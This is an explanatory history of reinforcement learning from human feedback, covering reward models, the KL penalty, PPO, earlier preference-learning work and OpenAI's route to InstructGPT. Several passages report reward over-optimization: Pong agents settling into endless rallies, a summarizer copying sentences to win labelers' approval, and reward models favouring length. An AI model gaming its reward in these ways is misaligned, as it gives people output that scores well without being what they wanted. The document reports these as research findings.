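# OpenAI's adoption of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why academic research followed

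## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine learning model on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. A few academic groups studied the idea before OpenAI took it up in 2017, and it stayed a small field until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant trained this way. Within about a year, RLHF had become one of the busiest topics in machine learning. People still disagree about whether the main cause was OpenAI's published results, the free datasets and software that came later, or the commercial success of chat assistants.

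For language models, the standard method has three stages. Engineers first train the model to imitate answers written by people. They then ask people to compare the model's answers, and use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earns reward, to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined most of these parts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Others copied the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026)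 calls this recipe canonical but adds that laboratories now run many more stages.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it responds to a question by continuing the text. Lambert shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The output named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat, and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built through further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

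Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of a language model's shift from continuing text to answering prompts. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now it trains on prompts followed by good answers. When the prompts are instructions, researchers call this instruction tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Some came from customers of OpenAI's commercial service, and hired labelers wrote the others, along with the answers.

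Imitation is limited because the model learns to reproduce one particular answer word by word, and the data don't rank acceptable answers or show what to avoid. Getting better at predicting what people would write also doesn't always mean producing answers they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues found that after a single pass through the examples, their models began to get worse at predicting answers they had not seen, which is normally the signal to stop training. But people preferred the output of models that had trained for longer, so the team continued for 16 passes.

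### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise, such as the score in a video game. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can produce that number by checking the model's answer, and laboratories later built a separate method on such checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). But no one can write a formula that scores how good a summary is or how tactful a reply is.

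*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why rewards can be hard to specify, using the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, and many tasks are easier to judge than to do. For example, someone watching a simulated robot with a nonhuman body can tell a good backflip from a bad one without knowing how to steer the joints.

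Raters compare answers instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute scores in early experiments and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. In tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores. But a comparison does not show how strong the preference was, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the preferred answer may still be bad if the other was worse.

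The judgements are also noisy. The labelers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four options, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. On two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other. Any method that treats every judgement as correct will therefore learn many errors, so reward models treat judgements as probabilistic.

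### From comparisons to a score

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Here z is the gap between two answers' scores, so equal scores give 0.5. If the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2, the gap is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points also predicts who wins. In chess, a gap of about 174 points gives the same 0.73. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding 100 to every score would not change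 any of them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and engineers usually rescale them before the next stage.

The reward model itself is normally a copy of the language model with a new final layer, one that outputs a single number where the old layer predicted the next word. Training shows it both answers from a comparison and computes a loss, a number that is small when the prediction was good:

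loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the labeler chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 0.27, the loss is −log(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, and a surprising judgement changes the scores more than an expected one. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each reading by having labelers rank four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

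Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than any team of people could judge. A reward model makes these trials possible because it can score answers that no one has read. In each of their main runs, Ziegler and colleagues had the language model write two million answers, but they relied on at most about 60,000 human judgements per run.

The formula has weaknesses that its users knew about. People make mistakes at a fairly steady rate however obvious the choice, but the formula implies that they almost never do when the two scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time. A single score also cannot represent two groups of labelers who want opposite things. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model mostly reflected the preferences of their labelers and of the researchers who wrote the instructions.

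### Training against the score

In the third stage, the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each round has only one prompt, one answer and one score, which is very short for reinforcement learning. People don't need to write or label anything while this process runs.

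The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a reliable one only for text like the text it trained on. Push the policy hard enough and it will drift into odd regions where the score is high and the writing is bad. Researchers call this over-optimization: the reward model's score keeps rising after people have stopped finding the answers any better. The standard defence is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

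r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage began. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

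An answer with a log-ratio of 4 is about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. If its reward is 1.2 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which leaves 0.8. A plainer answer with a reward of 1.0 and a log-ratio of 1 is left with 0.9, so the policy scores higher by producing the plainer answer.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still meaningful and to preserve some variety in the policy's output. In their style experiments, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Back to Basics* (2024) also treats the penalty as crucial, because text loses coherence when training optimizes only for the reward.

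How much the penalty restrains the policy depends heavily on β. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales. At a β of 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. At a β of 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (The same solution is the starting point of direct preference optimization, or DPO, a 2023 method that trains on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.)

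No one can compute that ideal policy directly, because that would mean scoring every possible answer, so training moves towards it gradually. OpenAI did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. To estimate how much each part of an answer contributed to its score, PPO trains another network, the value model, which predicts the final reward at each word. In Lambert's example, an answer earns a reward of 0.73, and the value model predicts 0.45 at the first word and 0.73 by the last. Because the reward is 0.28 higher than the early prediction, PPO makes the early words noticeably more likely, but it doesn't adjust the last word, where the prediction matched the reward. If an answer does worse than predicted after a word, PPO makes that word less likely.

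PPO also limits how far the policy can move on each batch of answers. Generating answers is slow, so the algorithm reuses each batch, typically taking between one and four training steps on it. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers, and large steps based on outdated answers can severely damage it. PPO therefore tracks how much the probability of each word has changed since the batch began. Once a word it is encouraging has become, say, 20% more likely, that word drops out of the update, as does a word it is discouraging that has become 20% less likely. This limit resets with every batch, whereas the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point for the whole run.

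### What a run requires

RLHF with PPO uses four models (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), while supervised fine-tuning uses one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, and four take up 56. The policy and the value model are also being trained, so each needs additional memory several times its own size for the intermediate quantities of training. The policy must generate text during training, so a team needs software that can do both quickly. Even at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of six billion parameters throughout, including for their policy of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training at the largest size could be unstable.

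A reward model trained on comparisons of the starting model's answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and the remedy is to have people compare the policy's current answers. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with the labelling company Scale AI, and paused training whenever the judgements fell behind schedule. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one trained on a fixed set, but fresh comparisons made no real difference for the simpler style tasks. Lambert concedes that the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented, but he points to early reports on Claude and Llama 2, which describe repeated rounds of collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same practice in commercial systems.

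A university group in 2022 would have struggled with nearly every item on this list. It could not fine-tune GPT-3 on its own machines, because OpenAI sold access to the model and kept the parameters. It had no customers, who supplied most of the prompts in the InstructGPT work. It would also have had to pay for comparisons. Lambert, who has run RLHF projects at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the data budgets open groups could not afford were between $100,000 and $1 million. His example of a smaller contract lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000, and a good share of the early batches is discarded. These are one practitioner's figures from the market after ChatGPT, when labelling companies could choose their clients and favoured large or famous ones, so the same work may have cost less earlier.

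Reinforcement learning is also unstable and hard to tune. Post-training is everything done to a language model after it learns next-word prediction from large text collections. Lambert estimates that working out a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final few runs, because theory offers little guidance on the settings and teams find them by trial and error. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instability of the reinforcement learning stage led some researchers to replace it with a second round of supervised fine-tuning.

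## Who worked on learning from preferences before OpenAI, and what did the 2017 paper add?

Computer scientists trained software on human approval well before OpenAI did. In the early 2000s Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a program in an online text world called LambdaMOO that adjusted its behaviour to rewards from the other users. Later researchers had a person watch an agent (a program that chooses actions) and either score what it did or say which of two behaviours was better. Christiano and colleagues took up the comparison approach in 2017, six years after academics first published it, and made it work on much harder tasks. The idea had been in print for more than a decade by 2022, so it can't by itself explain why so many researchers turned to RLHF after that.

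### Scoring an agent's actions

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a Tetris-playing agent by rewarding or punishing its moves. The agent fitted a linear model to those rewards, using 22 measurements of the board such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes. It then chose the placement it predicted the trainer would reward most. If the model predicted a reward of 1 for a placement and the trainer gave 3, the update would raise the weight on every measurement that had gone up with that placement and lower the weight on every one that had gone down.

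This was already a learned model of human approval, nine years before the OpenAI paper, but Knox and Stone didn't then apply reinforcement learning. Their agent looked only one move ahead because they assumed the trainer had considered the long-run consequences when scoring the move.

Nine people trained agents, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest comparable program that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the human-trained agents' peak performance was low compared with a genetic algorithm that cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games of practice. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

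Knox and Stone also knew that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues measured this effect in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. For the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, so everyone scored the same first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average score for that step was 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably, and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well.

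An algorithm that treats such scores as a fixed measure of an action's worth can unlearn good behaviour once the trainer stops praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, which treats a score as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour. They used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because a person judging two options side by side applies the same standard to both.

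Neither method was suited to long training runs. COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, and Christiano and colleagues considered that infeasible for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of play.

### Rankings in place of rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning began in 2011, when two European groups independently published versions of it at the same conference. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that numerical rewards were arbitrary, citing a study of medical treatment that had assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Their method learned to rank the actions available in each situation from comparisons between pairs of actions. A comparison is useful even when neither action is the best one, so the method could learn from situations that an older method discarded.

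No person supplied these pairs. The first of two case studies covered balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. A simulator repeatedly simulated what followed each action, added up the numerical rewards, and recorded a preference when one action's average was clearly higher. The second case study, on medical treatment, kept several goals separate. It counted one outcome as better than another only if it was at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so in some pairs neither outcome was preferred.

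The other group, in Paris, worked on swarm robotics. What matters there is the behaviour of the whole swarm, so an engineer can hardly write a reward for one robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell which of two attempts was better. Their method was a loop. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert wants and picks something new to try. The estimate is a weighted sum:

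J(u) = w · u

Here u lists the share of time the robot spent in each kind of situation, and w gives each kind a weight. If the robot spends 70% of its time moving freely and 30% pressed against a wall, and the weights are 1 and −1, the behaviour scores 0.4. Each ranking adds a constraint on w, because the behaviour the expert preferred should get the higher score.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) refined the loop by choosing demonstrations that would make good use of the expert's time. For each candidate behaviour, the algorithm estimates how good the best known behaviour would be under the weights that would fit if the expert preferred the candidate, and under those that would fit if the expert didn't. On the valley problem and a simulated cancer treatment, it took about 15 rankings to match a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. But the expert was again a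 formula, which on the valley problem preferred whichever attempt reached the top soonest.

Akrour and colleagues noticed that a person might like or dislike only part of a behaviour, and proposed learning from fragments as future work. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published a method that learned from comparisons of short runs, also with simulated judgements.

In a 2013 workshop survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that the approach had become popular but that it was still unclear what exactly preference learning was. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues gave a fuller account in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). Its four authors included members of both 2011 groups, and they submitted it in December 2016, six months before the OpenAI paper appeared.

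### Ratings for translation

Translation researchers wanted human feedback because quick ratings cost far less than the professional reference translations usually used for training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained a translation system by reinforcement learning on simulated ratings. They distorted an automatic quality score to imitate coarse, erratic or biased raters, and the system still improved.

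Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used feedback from real people in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They collected ratings for 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward. They also found that ratings on a five-point scale, once adjusted for each rater's habits, were more reliable than comparisons between pairs of translations. OpenAI's researchers found the opposite with robots and later with text, so whether comparisons work better seems to depend on the task and on how carefully researchers process the ratings.

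### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Brown and Amodei worked at OpenAI, and their co-authors Leike, Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their system ran three processes at once, so its agent never had to wait for human feedback. The agent practised a task and tried to maximise the reward that a neural network predicted. The system sent a person pairs of clips from the agent's practice, each one to two seconds long, and the person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The network kept training on all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a clip's score equal to the sum of its predicted rewards.

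The reward model was a group of networks, normally three, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons. The system sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most.

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure success. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped telling the agent when a life or an episode had ended, because that would have hinted at the goal. Most of the judges were contractors who received a sentence or two of instructions, such as to prefer the clip where the robot moves further to the right. They typically answered in three to five seconds.

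| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Better than the true reward on one game, well short on others |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Authors | Lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Learned in under an hour |
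| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Authors | Mostly succeeds, but changes of background confuse it |

The researchers also trained agents on the true reward and on simulated judgements that followed it exactly. On the robot tasks, agents needed between the same number of human comparisons as simulated ones and twice as many to do equally well. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for the steps that usually lead to success.

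Human feedback could help in the same way. Contractors comparing clips of a four-legged robot had instructions to prefer those where it stood upright, and their feedback worked better than simulated feedback. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any reward. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the resulting agent beat the one trained on the game's own score.

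The other Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They also came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but learned more slowly, and they never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse on most games. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Every result with human judges on these benchmark tasks comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, so small differences between human and simulated comparisons don't mean much.

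One experiment showed why the three processes had to run together. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. This was an early case of the over-optimization that OpenAI later saw in language models.

### What was inherited and what was new

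Christiano and colleagues said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting judgements closely followed Wilson's. The formula for turning comparisons into scores dated from 1952. The idea of asking about the pairs where the reward model was least certain also came from earlier work, and on some tasks it produced worse results than choosing pairs at random.

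The 2017 paper applied learning from preferences at a new scale. Christiano and colleagues wrote that earlier tasks either had at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) or were small and discrete, with rewards that were linear functions of hand-coded features. That description doesn't quite fit *APRIL*, whose features came from automatically clustering the robot's sensor readings, though its score was still a weighted sum. The 2017 robots had up to dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents worked only from the pixels on the screen. The researchers handled these harder tasks by using deep neural networks to choose actions and to predict what people would prefer. The networks also introduced instability, so the researchers needed several of them and a steady supply of new comparisons.

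The paper's other advance was to reduce the human labour needed. Each Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, and a person scoring every action would have had to watch all of it. With a learned reward model, about five hours of judging was enough. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one run required $36 of labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computing. They said the reward model had cut the need for human involvement by a factor of roughly 1,000, and that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit because computing already cost almost as much as the labour.

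With Akrour's method, people judged whole attempts, which took longer than judging the short clips used in the 2017 experiments. The shorter clips helped the 2017 experiments use about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's with less than ten times as much human time.

Using human judges was less novel, since TAMER and COACH had also done so. But research on preferences had relied heavily on simulated experts, which are formulas and don't get tired or misread a clip as people can. The lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, which cite work as recent as 2024, still describe research in this area as mostly focused on simulated users.

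### Why OpenAI did the work

The authors explained the work in terms of AI safety. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Learning from human preferences*, presented the method as a step towards safe AI because it removed the need for people to write goals by hand, where even a small mistake could lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017) gave the same reason in its own announcement. In the paper, Christiano and colleagues connected this problem to a wider concern that the objectives of reinforcement learning systems might not match human values.

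Academics had also started from goals that were hard to specify. The Paris group couldn't write a reward for a robot in a swarm, and Cheng and colleagues didn't want to assign a number to a patient's death. They wanted to make reinforcement learning usable where rewards were missing. The safety researchers also cared about what would happen when the systems became much more powerful, so they treated learning from comparisons as the start of a longer programme.

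Christiano described that programme in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system, or get it to do what people intend, was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He was most interested in possible remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them make judgements they couldn't make alone.

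But before 2017, by his account, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in what might go wrong with it later. Many alignment researchers thought the same. The remedies also relied on learning from expensive feedback, so no one could build them until the basic method worked. He worked on RLHF partly to make that later work possible and partly to persuade others that it was worth doing.

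Christiano had considered a version with simulated feedback, which would have shown that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. That choice may have greatly affected how others received the paper. Simulated feedback would have made it look much more like existing academic work, and would have left open whether ordinary contractors could give good enough judgements.

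The essay is a retrospective defence, written when some people in AI safety were arguing that RLHF had done harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable. Still, the documents from 2017 give the same motive, and there was little reason to invent it then, because no one was selling products trained this way. The experiments covered only the first part of the programme. A backflip is easy to judge, so the experiments offered no evidence about tasks that are hard to judge.

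### Who deserves the credit

Authors often cite the 2017 paper as the founding work of RLHF, and researchers from the older field have some grounds for complaint. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace modern RLHF to the two papers of 2011. They write that the new name came later, mainly through papers from 2021 and 2022, and at first referred to the same concept. Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, so he has a stake in who gets credit. But Christiano and colleagues conceded most of the point when they wrote that their approach was basically Akrour's.

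OpenAI never claimed the idea as its own. In its announcement, it linked to several earlier systems and claimed only to have scaled the approach up to much more complicated tasks. People had doubted that the approach would scale. The 2012 work had shown that 15 answers from a formula could get a simulated car out of a valley. It had not shown that contractors watching two-second clips could train a neural network to play Pong from the screen, or that doing so would cost about $60.

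Someone else might soon have combined human feedback with deep learning if OpenAI had not. In September 2017, three months after the OpenAI paper, *Deep TAMER* extended Knox and Stone's method to deep networks and the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. This result is much narrower than one from a set of 15 benchmark tasks, since it covers one game and each trainer's average came from only two rounds. Still, it suggests that the combination was a fairly natural next step by then.

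Academics probably deserve credit for the idea and most of the parts, and OpenAI and DeepMind for showing that it could work on hard tasks at a cost almost any laboratory could afford. The change of name from "preference-based reinforcement learning" to "RLHF" obscured the earlier work more than anything in the 2017 paper did. Researchers who arrived after ChatGPT and searched for "RLHF" would have found OpenAI's language model papers much more easily than a decade of papers under the older name.

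## How did OpenAI get from Atari games to ChatGPT?

OpenAI took a little over five years to get from Atari games to ChatGPT, and the basic method changed little in that time. But the language models grew from 774 million parameters to at least 175 billion, and the researchers had to learn how to work with labelers, which they did badly at first. From 2020 they also had customers, who gave them realistic requests to train on and a commercial reason to continue.

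### A summariser that learned to copy

Several of the 2017 authors kept working on Atari and in 2018 published a version that learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons. OpenAI's researchers then turned to language. Ziegler and colleagues argued in 2019 that people usually express complicated values in words, and that longer-term safety proposals such as amplification would need people and AI systems to talk to each other. Three of the 2019 paper's eight authors (Christiano, Amodei and Brown) had also worked on the 2017 paper.

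They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the easier tasks, it continued an extract from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After the model trained on 5,000 human choices, labelers preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time and its descriptive ones 86%. Training on 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The team also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews, but people preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

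The harder tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, with up to 60,000 human choices for each. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news. But the model mostly copied instead of summarising, taking whole sentences from the text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Its only real skill was skipping greetings and other preamble. Labelers slightly preferred a program that returned the first three sentences.

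One reason was that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. The copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on 8 posts and 19 articles, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names.

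Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to do. Because the system collected judgments continuously during training, the researchers often discovered poor labeling only after the model had learned from it. The labelers' judgments didn't match what the researchers wanted. This wasn't over-optimization in the usual sense, since the labelers did prefer the copied sentences.

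Another run failed because of a bug. While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever labelers liked least. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two reversals kept the text close to ordinary English. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

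### Closer work with labelers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed the labeling problem. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the work. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. By the end, labelers agreed with the researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Guessing would give 50%.

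The team trained only on Reddit posts this time. News was a poor test because labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, so a model could do well by copying. To limit the effect of length on people's judgements, the researchers also kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long. That left about 123,000 posts, for which they collected almost 65,000 comparisons.

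OpenAI's summarization models had the same design as GPT-3 but were smaller. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The largest model trained with human feedback, at 6.7 billion parameters, did better than the smaller one, and labelers gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

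Some of that improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between the two training methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After the team adjusted for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The same model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, almost matching a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

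The comparison with imitation was less fair than it looks, because the imitating models had learned from whatever Reddit users wrote, while the others learned from thousands of hours of carefully supervised labelling. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their results don't show that training on human comparisons works better than training on written examples that cost the same to collect. The reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing. Fine-tuning the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or ten days on 32 graphics processors.

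### The over-optimization curve

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a policy is optimized too heavily against a reward model. They trained a series of policies, each with a different KL penalty, against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people's actual approval peaked and then fell. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

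This also happened with ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. The researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that a given measure scored highest. As they chose from larger sets, the summaries picked using ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those picked using the reward models, and at a much lower quality. So learned rewards had the same weakness as the automatic measures that language researchers already used, but optimizing for them improved summaries more before the weakness appeared.

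The reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version of the model picked the original over the altered summary 97% of the time. But it also favored longer summaries. Given a summary and an edited version that was both better and shorter, it chose the edit 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. OpenAI later reported a similar problem with ChatGPT.

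### Customers for GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. Customers wanted GPT-3 to do useful work, but it had learned only to continue text. Long Ouyang explained in Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that someone who wanted a summary might have to enter several articles with their summaries, followed by the new article, so that a summary was the natural continuation.

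He said that members of OpenAI's alignment team thought of applying RLHF to GPT-3 immediately after the API launched. Christiano, who managed the team, wrote the original proposal. By Ouyang's account, they generally aimed to bring models closer to what people wanted, and making them better was sometimes a side effect. But a customer paying for summaries would hardly distinguish between the two, so with the API, the safety team's research also became a way to improve the company's product.

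It also supplied data. GPT-3 didn't respond well to plain instructions, so customers rarely wrote them, and the team first hired labelers to write some. OpenAI used these to train a model with supervised fine-tuning alone, and released it to customers as a test version in early 2021. Its users did write instructions, and OpenAI collected the ones they typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified them that their prompts might be used to train later versions. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal information.

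About 40 contractors did the labelling. The team had screened them for their ability to recognise harmful text and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. The training data came from three sets of prompts, whose sizes Ouyang and colleagues listed as follows:

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
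| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

These requests looked quite different from academic test questions. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than the model trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Labelers preferred the final InstructGPT model to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%.

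### InstructGPT's results

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When labelers compared the largest InstructGPT with GPT-3, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with text that helped it follow instructions. Two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best such text, spending an hour each. With the winning text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 still lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the later training stages added something beyond imitation.

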